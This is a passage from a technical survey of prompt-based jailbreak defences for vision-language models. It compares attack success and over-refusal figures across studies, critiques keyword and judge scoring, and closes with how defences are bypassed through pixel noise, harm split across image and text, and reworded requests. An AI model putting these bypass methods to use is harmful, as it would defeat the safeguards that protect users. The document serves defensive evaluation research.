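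To separate these, a researcher could give each request a rationale written for a different one. The verdict should stay the same, so a harmful request should get a rationale from another harmful request, and a harmless request one from another harmless request. Otherwise the model might just follow the verdict. The template and approximate length should also stay the same. Every request should receive a rationale, because a self-check would otherwise determine which requests enter the comparison.

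A test could pair the request about a child and wine with a rationale about forged parking permits. If the model starts answering, the rationale's content matters. If it refuses as often as it does with the right rationale, the refusal does not depend on the specific analysis, and one fixed text would do. The test should also use rationales from the same topic, such as one about a child and cigarettes. If these work as well as the model's own, stored rationales could replace newly written ones, much as AdaShield-A stores prompts.

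A lower attack success rate would not be enough to judge the effect of the added rationale. A wrong rationale may confuse the model into answering off topic, which a scorer would count as harmless, so off-topic answers need a separate count. Testing harmless requests is just as important, because a rationale that only makes the model more cautious in general would not reduce false refusals.

The test doesn't need to be large, because each request is tried with both rationales. If the outcomes differ on 40 of 500 harmful requests, and the correct rationale does better on 27 of those 40, its advantage is 2.8 points. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

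Long and colleagues did not run this test, so their results cannot show whether the stated intention has to be correct. Jiang and colleagues' comparison of RapGuard with a static prompt would not settle the question either, because the prompts differ in wording as well as specificity. The closest comparison among the methods described so far is AdaShield's, in which a randomly chosen prompt kept about two-thirds of the pool's advantage over the fixed prompt on LLaVA. However, AdaShield's prompts were stored instructions, and an analysis of the actual picture might be harder to replace.

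## Scoring the defence without counting its own words as refusals

Any comparison of defences, including the test with swapped rationales, depends on how answers are scored. Researchers use keyword lists, judge models and people to determine whether answers to harmful requests are harmful and whether answers to harmless requests are refusals. Keyword lists cause the most trouble with defensive prompts, because the prompt changes the wording of an answer as well as whether the model complies.

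### One answer, three scorers

Suppose an operator prompts a model to consider safety before it replies. A user sends a photo of a dog and asks for the breed. The model outputs: "The request does not ask for harmful, illegal or unethical content, and the image has no hidden instructions. This is a border collie."

If a response uses the words "harmful" and "unethical" in its rationale and then correctly identifies the dog in a photograph as a border collie, a keyword list that includes those words classes it as a refusal. A judge model or a person would almost certainly class it as an answer, and the person could also check the breed against the photograph.

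Suppose the picture contains the words "fake parking permit", and the model writes the same opening and then explains how to make one. The opening still matches the keyword list, so the answer counts as a safe refusal, although the judge and the person would both call it harmful. The opening makes the defence look stricter on harmless requests and more effective on harmful ones than it really is.

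Researchers still use keyword matching because it is free and gives the same result every time. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 refusal phrases as its primary measure for about 215,000 answers. It also reports a judge model's results and acknowledges that the list can misclassify answers that contain a refusal phrase but still comply.

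Some evidence also supports phrase matching. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses it to measure over-refusal, and cites a study in which three annotators' judgements were close to the phrase-matching results on XSTest and a similar set, OKTest. In the paper's own check on fine-tuned models, Llama Guard 3 usually found less over-refusal than phrase matching did. Phrase matching can work well when a model refuses in stock phrases and rarely uses them otherwise. The second condition fails when a prompt makes the model discuss harm in every answer.

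*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that apologetic wording biased judge models by up to 15%, and the position of an answer by up to 30%. Position matters mainly when a judge compares two answers side by side. The apology effect matters more here because AdaShield's prompt tells the model to say "I am sorry". A judge that usually agrees with human labels may still have this bias, because most sets of labels do not control for it.

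### What happens to answers with no keywords

Keyword rules also differ in how they treat an answer that contains none of the listed phrases. Wang and colleagues counted it as harmful when they tested AdaShield, so an answer that misread the picture and rambled about something else would have counted as a successful attack. This rule gave undefended MiniGPT-v2 an ASR of 95.71% on FigStep, compared with 3.33% when a GPT model rechecked the answers, so the two methods must have disagreed on at least 92% of them.

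The choice of scorer reverses the vulnerability ranking of the three undefended models. Under keyword scoring, MiniGPT-v2 was the most vulnerable to FigStep and LLaVA the least. On the recheck, LLaVA was the most vulnerable and MiniGPT-v2 was by far the safest.

LLaVA's figures also show the opposite error. Its ASR was almost 17 points higher on the recheck than by keyword, so at least that share of its answers contained a refusal phrase but were still judged harmful. With AdaShield-A, ASR was 10.47% by keyword and 22.33% on the recheck, so the keywords missed at least half of the remaining harmful answers.

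Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, measured how well keyword scoring agrees with Llama Guard. They used Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the two methods agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each method assigned its labels at random at its usual rate. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Most of the values were negative or close to 0.

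This result is a little less damning than it sounds, because when a defence has removed nearly all harmful answers, two scorers can agree on most answers and still have a low kappa. For example, if each scorer calls 2 answers out of 100 harmful but they choose different ones, they agree on 96 answers, yet kappa is about −0.02. The low kappa does mean that neither method can be trusted to identify the few harmful answers that remain.

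Guo and colleagues also tried to fool the scoring by telling models to answer each question and then say "I'm sorry". On InternVL2, a model that follows instructions well, this instruction alone gave results that looked like a successful defence. An operator could therefore get a low keyword ASR without making any answer safer.

### The audit of 28,000 harmless answers

The most detailed evidence on how defensive prompts distort keyword scores comes from researchers who re-examined their own data. Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026), in *Auditing Inference-Time Defense Evaluation for Multimodal Large Language Models*, audited tests of eight open models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL families, with 4 to 38 billion parameters. They had tested three defences, separately and in combination:

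- A fixed safety prompt in the style of AdaShield-S, with no pool of stored prompts.
- A rationale prompt, also fixed. It tells the model to reason step by step about whether the text asks for "harmful, illegal, or unethical content", whether the image hides instructions, and whether the response could be misused. If any answer is yes, the model should refuse.
- A noise defence, which makes five copies of the image with different random noise, runs the model on each and takes a majority vote on whether the answers are safe.

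The stored files label the rationale prompt "Rap", after RapGuard, but it works in a single pass, with no separate rationale, self-check or second answer. The results are therefore only weak evidence about RapGuard itself. RapGuard's rationale need not appear in the answer that users see, and Jiang and colleagues did not score answers by keyword.

The harmless questions came from MMBench. There were 500 answers for each of 56 combinations of model and defence, including runs with no defence, which makes 28,000. Of these, 7,532 (27%) contained at least one refusal keyword. To estimate how many were real refusals, Nutfullin and colleagues had a judge model from the Haiku family label every flagged answer and about a tenth of the unflagged ones. A small number of direct refusals went into the count without the judge. Their estimate for each combination is

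$$\widehat{RR} = \frac{R_D + R_C + (f/n_s)\,A}{\hat D}$$

where $R_D$ is the number of direct refusals and $R_C$ the number of refusals the judge found among the flagged answers. $A$ is the number of unflagged answers, of which the judge saw a sample of $n_s$ and called $f$ refusals. $\hat D$ is the estimated number of usable answers, after removing empty and garbled ones.

The total came to about 138 refusals, or 0.52% of the usable answers. The keyword count was 54.6 times as high. Keyword matching also missed 27 of the 31 direct refusals because they contained no listed phrase.

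The figures for single combinations are much less certain than the total. In an invented example, 500 usable answers consist of 1 direct refusal, 300 answers with a keyword and 199 without one. The judge finds 3 refusals among the 300 and 1 in a sample of 20 from the 199. That 1 represents about 10 refusals among the 199, so the estimate is 14 refusals, or 2.8%. If the judge had labelled that one answer differently, the estimate would have been 0.8%. The 95% interval for 1 in 20 extends to about 24%, and at that upper limit the refusal rate for the 500 answers would be above 10%.

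The real data have the same problem. The highest rate for any combination was 3.24%, for InternVL2.5-8B-MPO with the AdaShield-style prompt. The judge labelled some answers twice and gave conflicting labels, so this rate can be as low as 0.4%, depending on which labels one keeps. The sampling intervals for some combinations reach 10.92%, and they don't account for the judge's errors.

### Why the rationale prompt caused most of the false flags

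The judge classed 7,376 of the flagged answers as ordinary answers. Of these false flags, 6,648 (90%) came from runs that included the rationale prompt. In 96.2% of those cases, the flagged answer matched the prompt's fixed series of questions, which the model had repeated, with phrases such as "not harmful, illegal, or unethical", before answering the user. "Harmful" and "unethical" are on the list of refusal keywords, and the rule flags them even when they are negated.

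Other false flags had nothing to do with safety. One model wrote "I cannot determine" because it could not work out the answer from the picture, and another repeated "I can't believe" from one of the answer options. Errors like these can occur with or without a defence, and they would distort a comparison less if they were equally common in all runs. The rationale prompt's false flags, however, appear only when that prompt is present, so keyword scores alone cannot show how much of the difference between runs with and without it comes from changed behaviour and how much from changed wording.

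These errors changed the paper's main conclusion. Its first version, from June 2026, had reported over-refusal of 97–100% for combined defences. Both combinations of defences in the later version include the rationale prompt, so a high keyword count would be expected even if the model answered every question. For two of the combinations with the rationale prompt, the sample contained no unflagged answers, probably because nearly every answer contained a keyword, so no refusal rate could be estimated.

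In the revised paper, Nutfullin and colleagues withdrew the claim of mass refusal and the results from three of the seven safety benchmarks. They also no longer report accuracy on MMBench because the prompts had left out the multiple-choice options.

### How reliable the corrected figure is

The judge was inconsistent about refusals. It labelled 580 answers twice and agreed with itself on 95.3% of them, but mostly because it called the answer "not a refusal" both times. A better measure for a rare label is positive agreement:

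$$\text{positive agreement} = \frac{2a}{2a + d}$$

where $a$ is the number of answers labelled as refusals both times and $d$ the number labelled as refusals only once. This was 18.2%. The two percentages together imply $a = 3$ and $d = 27$, so only 3 of the 30 answers that the judge ever called refusals got that label twice.

Nutfullin and colleagues argue that the 95.3% agreement makes it unlikely that the judge missed most of the real refusals. This is weak support, because agreement on a rare label will be high almost regardless of how good the judge is. For a rough estimate of how many it could have missed, suppose every refusal label was correct, but the judge missed many real refusals independently in each pass. It found 16.5 per pass on average, with 3 found in both passes, which would imply about $16.5^2/3 \approx 91$ real refusals, or 5.5 times as many as it found in an average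 pass.

Applying that factor to the full set would raise the estimate from 138 refusals to about 760, or 2.8%. Refusals that the judge misses every time would raise it further. But 760 is still only a tenth of the keyword count, so the retraction looks right even if 0.52% is too low.

A larger limitation is that MMBench consists of ordinary questions about pictures, few of which sound dangerous. A defence could have a refusal rate near zero on MMBench and still often refuse harmless questions that contain alarming words. The safety-reasoning prompt that Gou and colleagues tested raised LLaVA's refusals to about one in five on a harmless set that included such words.

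### Inflated safety scores on harmful requests

For harmful requests, the audited rule used two lists of fifteen phrases. One listed refusal phrases, such as "I cannot" and "unsafe", and the other listed compliance phrases, such as "follow these steps". The rule counted an answer as safe if it contained any refusal phrase or if it contained no compliance phrase. An answer with no listed phrase therefore counted as safe, whereas Wang and colleagues would have called it harmful. MiniGPT-v2's off-topic answers would probably have earned a high safety score under this rule.

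A harmful answer could count as safe if it opened with a safety analysis containing the word "harmful", which would override "follow these steps" later on, or if it gave instructions without using any of the fifteen compliance phrases. An empty answer also counted as safe. Three of the Qwen models had returned only empty text on harmless questions until the researchers corrected the prompt format, and the tests on harmful requests used the uncorrected format.

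With the rationale prompt, InternVL3.5-8B's safety score on FigStep rose from 88.2% to 100%. The prompt may have made the model refuse every request, or the model may have complied with some requests and been scored as safe because every reply contained the word "harmful". Nobody can now tell which happened, because only the totals survive, not the individual answers.

Nutfullin and colleagues searched 274 answers to harmful requests from various runs for scoring errors. They removed 28 garbled answers before making the comparison with the judge shown below.

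| | Judge: harmful | Judge: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords: harmful | 30 | 42 |
| Keywords: safe | 13 | 161 |

The keyword rule passed 13 of the 43 answers that the judge considered harmful. It also flagged as harmful 42 answers that the judge considered harmless, so it overstated harm overall in this sample. Because the sample was not random, its error rates cannot be applied to the benchmark scores. The sample shows that some harmful answers got past the rule, but it is unknown how much this raised any particular defence's score.

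Some scores also fell when defences were added. On HarmBench, a text-only set of harmful requests, InternVL2.5-8B-MPO went from 97.5% safe to 85.0% with the AdaShield-style and rationale prompts together. Nutfullin and colleagues treat this drop as a reason to repeat the test with proper scoring, and do not claim that the prompts made the model less safe. That seems right, because the scoring rule mislabels both safe and unsafe answers.

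### When the image never reached the model

Scoring cannot correct a test in which the model received the wrong input. The audit excluded three groups of inputs, totalling 4,180 of the 9,000 harmful inputs in the original plan.

The first was MM-SafetyBench, with 1,680 inputs. The software was supposed to print the key phrase, such as the name of an illegal product, in the image. Instead it printed the rephrased question, which leaves that phrase out. A model could have given a harmless answer because the harmful part of the request was missing.

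Another 2,000 inputs came from the multimodal part of JailBreakV, a collection of jailbreaks. Images existed for only 360 of these inputs, and the software could send the text alone without reporting an error. The remaining 500 inputs were supposed to test an adversarial patch, a small area of the image that an attacker optimises to control the model, but their images contained printed text and a random rectangle instead.

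Of the 4,820 remaining inputs, 500 are FigStep images and the rest are text. The project was planned as a broad test of multimodal defences, but it has usable safety results for only one kind of image attack, and those results depend on the keyword rule.

### A scoring procedure

Nutfullin and colleagues recommend linking every result to the exact input, software versions, returned text and scoring method. The procedure below draws on that advice and on the other errors described above.

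1. Confirm that the image arrived. Save the exact image and text sent for each request, with a hash (a short code that changes if the file changes). Open a sample of the images and compare them with the benchmark's instructions. Ask the undefended model to read or describe them too. If an image fails to load, the run should stop rather than continue with text alone.

2. Store every answer in full, as the user would see it, along with the model version and the defensive prompt. Record empty answers, errors and majority votes separately. Set a generous length limit. The audited runs had a limit of 256 tokens, and a long safety analysis could use up much of that before any harmful instructions appeared.

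3. Judge the meaning without revealing the defence. Give the judge the original request, the image and the whole answer, but leave out the defensive prompt. Mix answers from all the defences in random order. Ask separately whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal, since an off-topic answer is neither. The opening may still give the defence away, so judge some answers again with the safety preamble removed. If a different verdict follows although the rest of the answer is unchanged, the judge is reacting to the wording.

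4. Check a sample by hand, from every defence and from the undefended model. People should review all the answers in the rarer class and a random sample of the rest. For example, suppose the judge calls 20 of 500 answers harmful and a person confirms 16. The person then checks 96 of the other 480 and finds 1 more, which stands for 5. The corrected estimate is 21 harmful answers, or 4.2%. Keywords are still useful at this stage for finding answers to review, particularly where they disagree with the judge.

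5. Report the results on harmful and harmless requests together, for the same model with and without the defence, and include harmless requests that sound risky. Give an interval for each rate. For $k$ cases in $n$ answers, with $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

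With 15 harmful answers out of 500, the rate is 3% and the interval runs from 1.8% to 4.9%. With none out of 500, the interval still extends to about 0.8%. These intervals account only for chance in which requests were tested. If the rate comes from a hand-checked sample, as in step 4, the interval has to be wider, because each harmful answer in the sample stands for several others.

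## How much protection independent tests find

A developer who tests a defence also chooses the scorer, the requests and the rival methods, so results from other groups are a useful check. Four later comparisons include prompt-based defences developed by other groups. Two are benchmarks, *MMJ-Bench* and OmniSafeBench-MM (Jia and colleagues). The other two, *DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) and *SafeSteer* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), each propose a new defence and compare it with older ones. These two groups have an interest in the older defences doing badly, but no obvious reason to favour one older defence over another.

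### AdaShield on six older models

MMJ-Bench took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and turned each into a FigStep image, an SD+OCR image in the style of MM-SafetyBench, and a HADES image. It tested two versions each of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, plus Qwen-VL and InstructBLIP. It used the classifier released with HarmBench to identify harmful answers. The table gives average ASR over the six models, except in the VLGuard column, which covers only the four that the researchers retrained.

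| Attack | Undefended | AdaShield-S | AdaShield-A | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 25.1% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 8.5% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 22.2% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| HADES | 26.4% | 7.2% | 2.8% | 2.9% |

The researchers rank AdaShield-A first on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench and second to VLGuard on HADES. On the four models that both defences cover, AdaShield-A also ranks first on HADES, with an attack success rate of 1.1%. So a stored prompt did at least as well as retraining on these attacks, which is a strong result for a method that doesn't change the model's weights.

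AdaShield-A's rates all fit a test of 175 requests rather than 200, which suggests that the researchers used the other 25 to build the pool of stored prompts. If so, the prompts came from the same kind of input as the test, as they did in AdaShield's original experiments. This similarity may have improved AdaShield-A's results.

AdaShield-S had one bad result, raising Qwen-VL's ASR on HADES from 11% to 16% in the longer version of *MMJ-Bench*. That is ten more harmful answers out of 200, which could be chance. AdaShield-A's worst result was on ordinary questions, where it cut LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score from 30.6 to 15.2. The other five models either gained or lost at most 2.4 points.

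The researchers did not test AdaShield against pixel noise because its developers designed it only for structure-based attacks. The five noise attacks had average success rates of 36.5% to 42.1% with no defence, higher than any of the three attacks in the table. The noise itself may have contributed little, since the average with a blank image was 39.9%, presumably because the typed request was openly harmful. AdaShield's high ranking therefore covers only attacks that succeeded less often than a typed request with a blank image.

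### Which figures can be compared

Undefended rates differ widely between these studies, even for the same model and attack. All the rates below are for LLaVA-1.5 on FigStep images.

| Study | Requests | What counts as success | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Their own | Harmful, on-request and detailed answer | 15.47% |
| Zeng and colleagues | SafeBench | Llama Guard 3 calls the answer unsafe | 42.80% |
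| *MMJ-Bench* | HarmBench | HarmBench classifier calls it harmful | 50.5% |
| *MMJ-Bench* | HarmBench | GPT-4 calls it unsafe | 84.0% |

The last two rows score the same attack with two different judges. MMJ-Bench suggests that GPT-4 counts any description of harmful content as a successful attack, while the classifier looks for an answer to the harmful request. The GPT-4 prompt supports this explanation, since it includes the answer but not the request. MMJ-Bench scored the defended models only with the classifier, so it is unknown how AdaShield would score under GPT-4, the stricter judge.

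A rate of 10% with a defensive prompt could be a large improvement in one study and almost none in another. The safest comparison is between a defended and an undefended run in the same study, with the same model, attack and scorer. How two defences rank within a study is also informative, though the ranking can depend on the scorer.

### AdaShield-S and ECSO on GPT-4o

Jia and colleagues tested 13 defences on three models and reported exact attack success rates for GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024. They used four attacks, and all except FigStep are newer than those in MMJ-Bench's table. CS-DJ surrounds the harmful part with distracting sub-images, MML encodes the request so that the model has to decode it before answering, and HIMRD splits the harm between image and text. An attack counts as successful if the answer scores at least 3 out of 10 for harmfulness, at least 3 out of 5 for fit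 to the request and at least 3 out of 5 for detail.

| Attack | Undefended | AdaShield-S | ECSO | MLLM-Protector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 9.67% | 1.27% | 8.27% | 4.60% |
| HIMRD | 12.87% | 1.40% | 5.67% | 3.73% |
| CS-DJ | 23.00% | 9.07% | 13.20% | 14.87% |
| MML | 56.60% | 37.93% | 27.47% | 0.27% |

AdaShield-S has the third-lowest average attack success rate of the 13 defences, at 12.4%. It cut the success rates of FigStep and HIMRD by nearly nine-tenths, but MML's by only a third, probably because telling the model to inspect the image helps little while the request is still encoded. ECSO's self-check and MLLM-Protector's separate detector both judge the finished answer, where the harm is usually in plain words. But ShieldLM, which also filters outputs, left MML with a success rate of 56.27%.

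The static prompt AdaShield-S barely reduced the HIMRD attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which supported the complaint about static prompts, but it nearly eliminated the attack on GPT-4o. The comparison is loose because the scorers differ and GPT-4o had a much lower attack success rate without the defense. Still, a more capable model may be able to make the connection with only a fixed instruction to look for it, which would weaken the case for generating a rationale on such models.

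Jia and colleagues' table for GPT-4o has no results on harmless requests, so some of the reduction may come from a general increase in refusals.

### Why two tables disagree about ECSO and AdaShield

ECSO and AdaShield perform almost equally in Jiang and colleagues' RapGuard results, but Wang, Fok and Thing found a large gap between them. They tested MiniGPT-4 and a model they call LLaVA2, built on Vicuna-7B, on all 13 scenarios of MM-SafetyBench. Because they report each scenario separately, the table can average their rates for SD+OCR images over the nine scenarios that Jiang and colleagues used. It also converts Jiang and colleagues' harmless rates to ASR.

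| Defence | Jiang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B | *DefenSee*, LLaVA2 | *DefenSee*, MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 47.6% | 50.4% |
| ECSO | 13.9% | 33.3% | 40.3% |
| AdaShield-S | – | 0.7% | 8.0% |
| AdaShield-A | – | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| AdaShield, version not stated | 14.1% | – | – |

The undefended rates are within 3 points of each other, so neither they nor the choice of scenarios explains the disagreement. The version of AdaShield doesn't explain it either, since both versions beat ECSO by more than 30 points on both of *DefenSee*'s models. The target model is also unlikely to explain a tie. All three defences did about 7 points better on LLaVA2 than on MiniGPT-4, but AdaShield-S beat ECSO by about 32 points on each.

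The scoring method could explain much of ECSO's result. Wang, Fok and Thing average two attack success rates, one from GPT-4o and one from a keyword rule that counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack. The two rates can differ widely. For their own defence on MiniGPT-4 with SD+OCR images, they also report the keyword rate alone, and the figures imply that the keyword rule flagged 30 of 1,680 answers while GPT-4o flagged one. ECSO's second answers could easily be harmless without containing a listed refusal phrase. If GPT-4o judged 13.9% of them harmful, as in Jiang and colleagues' table, a keyword rate of 52.7% would produce the reported average of 33.3%.

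The same argument fails for AdaShield. Even if keywords flagged none of the AdaShield-S answers, an average of 0.7% means that GPT-4o judged at most 1.4% of them harmful, a tenth of the rate in Jiang and colleagues' table. Other outside tests with LLaVA-1.5-7B also found low rates for AdaShield-S, with 1.13% in Gou, Dong and colleagues' sample of MM-SafetyBench and 1.5% on MMJ-Bench's version of the attack. But AdaShield's developers measured 15.43% for AdaShield-A on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, close to Jiang and colleagues' figure.

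So AdaShield may leave anywhere from about 1% to 15% of these attacks successful on a LLaVA model, and the reason for the spread is unclear. RapGuard's rate in the same table is 2.9%, which is a big improvement on 14.1% but no improvement on the rates that outside groups measured for a single fixed prompt.

AdaShield's low rates in *DefenSee* came with many refusals of ordinary questions. AdaShield-S led one model to reject 19% of MM-Vet questions and the other to reject 30%, compared with 3% to 4% for ECSO. (Two tables in the paper disagree about which model is which.)

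### The closest outside test of a written risk analysis

None of the four comparisons includes RapGuard, so they cannot confirm or correct its figures. The closest is Zeng and colleagues' test of MRD, a method from another group that analyses the risks in the image and text and adds its observations to the prompt. They describe no self-check in MRD, so it resembles only the rationale half of RapGuard.

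| Model and test | Undefended | ECSO | MRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, FigStep | 42.80% | 25.40% | 40.20% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MM-SafetyBench | 37.62% | 26.59% | 38.31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, FigStep | 35.20% | 25.40% | 49.60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MM-SafetyBench | 15.13% | 12.65% | 12.86% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, FigStep | 12.60% | 13.20% | 6.60% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MM-SafetyBench | 2.73% | 2.85% | 2.39% |

MRD made almost no difference on LLaVA. On FigStep, it made Qwen2.5-VL worse by 14 points but roughly halved Qwen3-VL's rate. With 500 questions, both changes are too large to be due to chance. This may be because a written analysis helps only a model that draws the right conclusion from it, while for a weaker model it mainly spells out a request that was hard to read in the image. Zeng and colleagues did not examine this explanation.

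Their setup may also understate MRD's effect. They used the system prompt from MRD's experiments "to ensure consistency", apparently in every run. If that prompt contains safety instructions, the models tested without a defense still had some protection. They also sampled answers at temperature 1.0, which adds random variation, and cut them off at 128 tokens.

On Qwen2.5-VL, ECSO lowered the MM-Vet score from 57.5 to 16.1 but left refusals of harmless VLGuard requests unchanged at 21.33%, so a fault in the MM-Vet run seems at least possible. On Qwen3-VL, ECSO had no measurable effect on either attack.

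### Newer models and newer attacks

Without a defence, ASR was also lower on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B than on LLaVA-1.5-7B: 12.60% against 42.80% on FigStep, and 2.73% against 37.62% on MM-SafetyBench. The MM-SafetyBench figures exclude the illegal-activity scenario, which Zeng and colleagues used to develop their own defence. The 2.73% is the average of 0.52% for typed questions with a blank image, 1.98% for printed phrases and 5.69% for generated pictures.

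Jia and colleagues give undefended rates for a wider range of models.

| Model | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench attack | CS-DJ | MML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.20% | 5.14% | 9.73% | 15.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.20% | 2.87% | 14.27% | 7.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.80% | 24.22% | 32.00% | 50.67% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30.93% | 10.41% | 38.07% | 34.62% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 51.27% | 49.97% | 30.93% | 22.67% |

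All five models date from 2025, but their vulnerability varies widely. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 already resist most of the older attacks, so a defensive prompt can add little, while GLM-4.1V answers half of them. Defensive prompts have much more room to help the stronger models against the newer attacks, which work because those models are capable enough to follow them. LLaVA-1.5 had an ASR of 0% on CS-DJ and 0.67% on MML, presumably because it could not make sense of the inputs.

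Whether newer models appear safer depends partly on how answers are scored. On FigStep, Zeng and colleagues found Qwen3-VL-8B much safer than LLaVA-1.5, but Jia and colleagues found that attacks succeeded twice as often on Qwen3-VL-30B as on LLaVA-1.5. The two Qwen models differ in size, and the two studies used different requests. Jia and colleagues also count an attack as successful only if the answer is detailed, and an older model that tries to help with a harmful request may answer too vaguely to count.

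These rates are for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defensive prompt. None of the four comparisons reports rates for a closed model from 2025 or 2026 with a defensive prompt, and none uses results from developers' model cards. The best evidence here on a closed model is the GPT-4o table, but GPT-4o was much easier to attack than GPT-5.

### What a low starting rate leaves to gain

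A prompt can prevent only as many harmful answers as the model would otherwise give. Halving LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of 37.62% prevents 188 harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests, while halving Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of 2.73% prevents 14. The increase in false refusals may not be proportionally smaller on Qwen3-VL. If one request in a hundred is harmful and the prompt raises over-refusal by 2 percentage points on each model, then by the break-even formula given earlier, the prompt is worth using on LLaVA when a harmful answer is at least 11 times as bad as a false refusal, and on Qwen3-VL when it is at least 145 times as bad.

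A small gain is also hard to measure. To compare a rate $p_1$ without the prompt and $p_2$ with it, using separate sets of requests, each set needs about

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

requests. The usual choices are $z_{\alpha/2}=1.96$, which limits false positives to 5%, and $z_{\beta}=0.84$, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 2.7% to 1.4%,

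$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.0263+0.0138)}{0.013^2} \approx 1{,}860$$

so the test needs about 1,860 requests in each set, or 3,720 answers in total. For a fall from 37.6% to 18.8%, which is also a halving, 86 in each set are enough.

Running the same requests with and without the prompt is more efficient, because requests that the model handles safely both times no longer add noise. If the prompt only turns harmful answers into harmless ones, about 600 requests are enough. If it also turns some harmless answers into harmful ones, the number rises, and it returns to roughly 1,860 if a request's outcome with the prompt is unrelated to its outcome without it.

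SafeBench has 500 questions and MMJ-Bench used 200. With two separate sets of 500 questions, a tester would expect about 14 harmful answers without the prompt and 7 with it, and would detect the difference only about 30% of the time. MM-SafetyBench has 1,680 questions, which is enough for a paired test in most cases. Its 5,040 question-image pairs provide less information than the same number of independent requests, because each question appears three times.

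Scoring errors further increase the number of requests needed. If the scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the observed rates become about 3.7% and 2.4%, and each separate set needs roughly 2,800 requests. MRD's apparent improvement on Qwen3-VL, from 2.73% to 2.39%, is far too small for any of these test sets to confirm, as that would take about 34,000 requests in each set.

A tester who can send fewer requests can use attacks that still succeed often. About 110 requests in each set would be enough to detect a drop in success rate like the one AdaShield-S produced against MML on GPT-4o, from 56.60% to 37.93%.

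## How prompt defences are bypassed

Most of the success rates so far come from attacks prepared without the defence in mind. A defensive prompt depends on several steps, and an attacker who can change the input can target any of them. The model has to recognise the harm and then give the safety text more weight than the rest of the input. A system with stored prompts also has to find a suitable one, and a system like RapGuard needs a correct self-check and a correct rationale. These steps have to succeed again each time the attacker retries.

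### The model does not recognise the harm

AdaShield prompts the model to check the picture for harmful words or objects, but optimised pixel noise contains neither. Jain and colleagues explain that image encoders often inherit the weaknesses of the vision models they come from. Pixel changes too small to notice can make the encoder pass misleading vectors to the language model. A defensive prompt cannot correct those vectors, because it only adds text to the language model's input.

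Noise can also ruin what a model writes about an image. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a model with the standard CLIP encoder scored 121.30 for captions of clean photographs, but only 12.86 when noise could change each pixel value by up to 4 steps out of 255. With FARE, an encoder trained to resist such noise, the score fell from 108.69 to 67.22.

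Like a caption, a safety rationale is text generated from the image, so noise in the image could probably corrupt it too. This is an inference from attacks that aimed to spoil captions, and noise that makes a model comply with a harmful request might leave its description of the image intact. Fixed prompts have been tested directly. In Tang and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a written self-reminder stopped only about a fifth of the optimised attacks that otherwise succeeded.

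Harm that exists only in the combination of image and text is difficult for another reason: neither part looks suspicious alone. Zhang, Li and Lu (2025), in *CrossGuard*, tested models on VLGuard, where the harm is explicit, and on SIUO, which has 167 handmade cases of combined harm. These are the attack success rates with no added defence:

| Model | VLGuard (explicit harm) | SIUO (combined harm) |
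|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.38% | 95.81% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.73% | 41.56% |
| GPT-4o | 6.11% | 48.92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.21% | 23.95% |

The two test sets also differ in subject, so the way the harm is presented may not explain the whole gap. The SIUO rates for GPT-4o and Qwen don't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 167, which suggests that some cases are missing from the calculation.

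In a second experiment, which gives a closer comparison, Zhang, Li and Lu took openly harmful requests with related images and had a trained model reword the text to look harmless by itself. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 9.80% to 70.40% on GPT-4o and from 9.00% to 44.40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rewording can change what is requested, but increases this large are hard to explain by that alone.

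*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways in which models miss combined harm, with an example of each from SIUO. In one, a user asks how to invite a friend to play a piano duet "with both hands", but the picture suggests the friend may not be able to use both. The model overlooks this and writes an ordinary invitation. In the other, the model recognises that the request is about eating 1,000 burgers in 24 hours but not that this is dangerous to health.

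A rationale template might help with the burgers because it asks the model to consider risks. It is less likely to help with the duet if the model never notices the relevant detail. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), which introduced SIUO, lists three abilities a model needs for such cases: combining the two inputs, knowing the relevant facts and norms, and reasoning about consequences. An instruction can prompt a model to use these abilities but can't supply any it lacks.

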